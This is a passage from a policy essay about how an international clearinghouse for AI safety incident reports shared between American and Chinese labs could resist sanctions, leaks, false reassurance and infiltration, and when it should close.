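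*The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the United States objects to the International Criminal Court's claim that it can try citizens of countries that never joined it. A clearinghouse would claim no power over anyone, so it would be a less likely target. But if someone stole an American lab's model weights and the clearinghouse refused to tell Washington which lab had sent a report about the thief, officials would have a reason to threaten it with sanctions, which they have already used against the court. Benjamin Thorne, a scholar interviewed in *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026) about the court's dependence on American technology, suggests that Washington may regard the court as a test case for other institutions.

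China has used sanctions in a similar way. In March 2021 it sanctioned MERICS, a Berlin research institute that studies China, after the EU had sanctioned Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang.

A new body could avoid American suppliers more easily than the court can leave them. It could run its own email on open-source software, keep accounts in Swiss francs and Singapore dollars, and hold a year's costs in reserve. But it still could not serve its main purpose under sanctions, because American labs could not lawfully send it reports. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the EU to activate its Blocking Statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. The statute would not cover companies in Geneva or Singapore, which are outside the EU.

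Governments can also apply quieter pressure by withholding money or visas. The United States stopped paying its dues to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, when Palestine joined in 2011, and UNESCO lost 22% of its budget. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, so the UN General Assembly moved its debate on Palestine from New York to Geneva. To limit such pressure, a clearinghouse could cap each payer's share of its funding at 10%, collect the money a year in advance and meet only in host countries. If the host paid most of the costs, as Singapore does for the anti-piracy centre, the cap would have to be higher and the clearinghouse would depend on the host.

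### What members could do with the reports

Members, like outsiders, could use the notices to gather intelligence, and members would receive them legitimately. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argued in July 2026 that talks with China on AI serve American security. Chu said that talks give "visibility into where China is going" and that without them the United States could not understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chu was speaking about talks between governments, but intelligence officers and company strategists could use safety notices for the same purpose. For instance, if several notices mentioned agents that had worked unsupervised for weeks, readers would learn that some lab was running agents for that long.

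The clearinghouse could make leaks easier to trace by wording each lab's copy of a notice slightly differently. If an analyst can choose between two synonyms in each of four places, there are sixteen possible versions, enough for twelve labs. A leaker could defeat this by paraphrasing the notice, and two labs that compared copies would see the differences. The method also cannot detect a lab that uses a notice only for its own planning. Limiting what the notices contain is the better protection, as it is with Microsoft's early notices.

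Some labs might read everything and send nothing, but a lab's silence is weak evidence that it is withholding reports. Suppose twelve equally honest and equally accident-prone labs sent forty reports a year between them, an average of 3.3 each. If reports came at random, a particular lab would have about a 3.6% chance (e^−3.33) of sending none in a year, and the chance that at least one of the twelve sent none would be about 35%. After a silent year, the staff could privately ask a lab how it looks for near misses, but they should suspend it only if outside evidence showed that it had hidden something. Even asking privately would require the staff to count reports by sender, which group signatures would prevent.

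False reassurance could do more harm than silence. After a notice about shared servers, a lab that had barely looked might answer that it had checked and found nothing. Others would then believe the problem was rare. A lab could also falsely claim that its newest model lacked some dangerous skill, so that rivals and regulators would relax.

The clearinghouse should ask every lab what it searched as well as what it found. Anthropic's statement in July was credible partly because it gave the number of test runs examined. A lab can invent such a number, but the invention would be harder to explain if an accident later showed that the lab had never done the search. Claims about a model's abilities need an independent test.

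### Does any exchange with Chinese labs help a rival?

Some American politicians would reject any such clearinghouse. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have banned Americans from doing AI research with Chinese companies, arguing that any money or data that reached Chinese AI would eventually be used against the United States. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump has often said the country that leads in AI "wins". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by restricting chip sales, but cannot control the pace of AI development worldwide without China's cooperation.

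The argument has force because safety work often makes AI more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. The method improves models' performance as well as their behaviour. A lesson about sealing test environments could likewise let a Chinese lab run larger tests with fewer interruptions, and so finish its next model sooner.

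The usual reply is that the content can be limited to what helps defence. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let its members fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others could see. The fields of a standard reporting form could limit what labs share in the same way. Such agreements can also break down. The United States left the treaty in 2020 after accusing Russia of violations, and Russia left the following year.

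Americans would also benefit from information shared by Chinese labs. ABC News notes that Chinese models have become more popular with American companies. If a Chinese lab found that one of its open-weight models behaved dangerously under certain conditions, a notice could protect American businesses already running it.

Hawley's objection is therefore persuasive against detailed capability warnings, because nobody can neatly separate their use in defence from their use in development. It is much weaker against a notice about a misconfigured test, which would save a rival a few days at most and might prevent an accident that affected both countries. A clearinghouse that began with such notices would give away little of value to a rival, although a senator who considers any help to China unacceptable would still vote against it.

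### Rules for staff, auditors and closing down

| Safeguard | Possible rule | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Holding little and deleting soon | Destroy originals after 90 days and take no copies of labs' full logs | Whatever a thief copies before then |
| Split custody | Two of three custodians in different countries must agree to open a stored original | Reports that analysts are still working on |
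| Balanced staffing | Americans and Chinese hold equal numbers of board seats, and people from other countries read the originals | Third-country staff whom either side recruits |
| Outside audit | Auditors whom both governments accept check every quarter who opened which file | Misuse of a file that an analyst had good reason to open |
| Rotation | Analysts who know senders' names leave that post after three years | What former analysts remember |

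Keeping Americans and Chinese away from the originals protects them from pressure by their own governments, though it may seem unfair to good candidates. Meng's disappearance and the threat of arrest facing the court's American staff show how easily a government can act against its own citizens. The rule would exclude some of the best specialists, and the remaining analysts would need unusually good English and Chinese.

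Rotation also lets more people learn the senders' names. If three people knew the names at a time, three-year terms would let twelve people learn them over twelve years, instead of three people without rotation. Rotation is still worthwhile, because an analyst recruited by a foreign intelligence service would have access for three years at most.

Deleting records early can also put sources at risk. The GPDel found that Swiss intelligence had destroyed some of its correspondence with foreign services, and concluded that this was a poor way to protect sources, because officials who knew nothing about a former source might accidentally expose that person. An analyst updating an old notice could expose its sender in the same way. For each notice, the clearinghouse should therefore keep a short list, without the sender's name, of details that must never appear in the notice or its updates.

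The founding treaty should also say when the clearinghouse must close. It should close if, for example, a government obtains original reports by force or theft, the American or Chinese government sanctions it, or the host country joins sanctions against a member lab. The staff would stop accepting reports that day, warn every lab and destroy the decryption keys, which would make the stored originals unreadable. The reserve would pay their salaries while they finished.

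Deciding who may invoke the rule is harder. If either government could close the clearinghouse alone, it could threaten to do so whenever it disliked a notice. If both had to agree, a government that had infiltrated the clearinghouse could keep it open by refusing. A compromise would let either government suspend new reports for 30 days while the auditors investigated, and let the auditors decide whether to close the clearinghouse permanently. But someone would have to discover the problem first, which could take decades, as it did with the CIA's 48-year secret ownership of Crypto AG.
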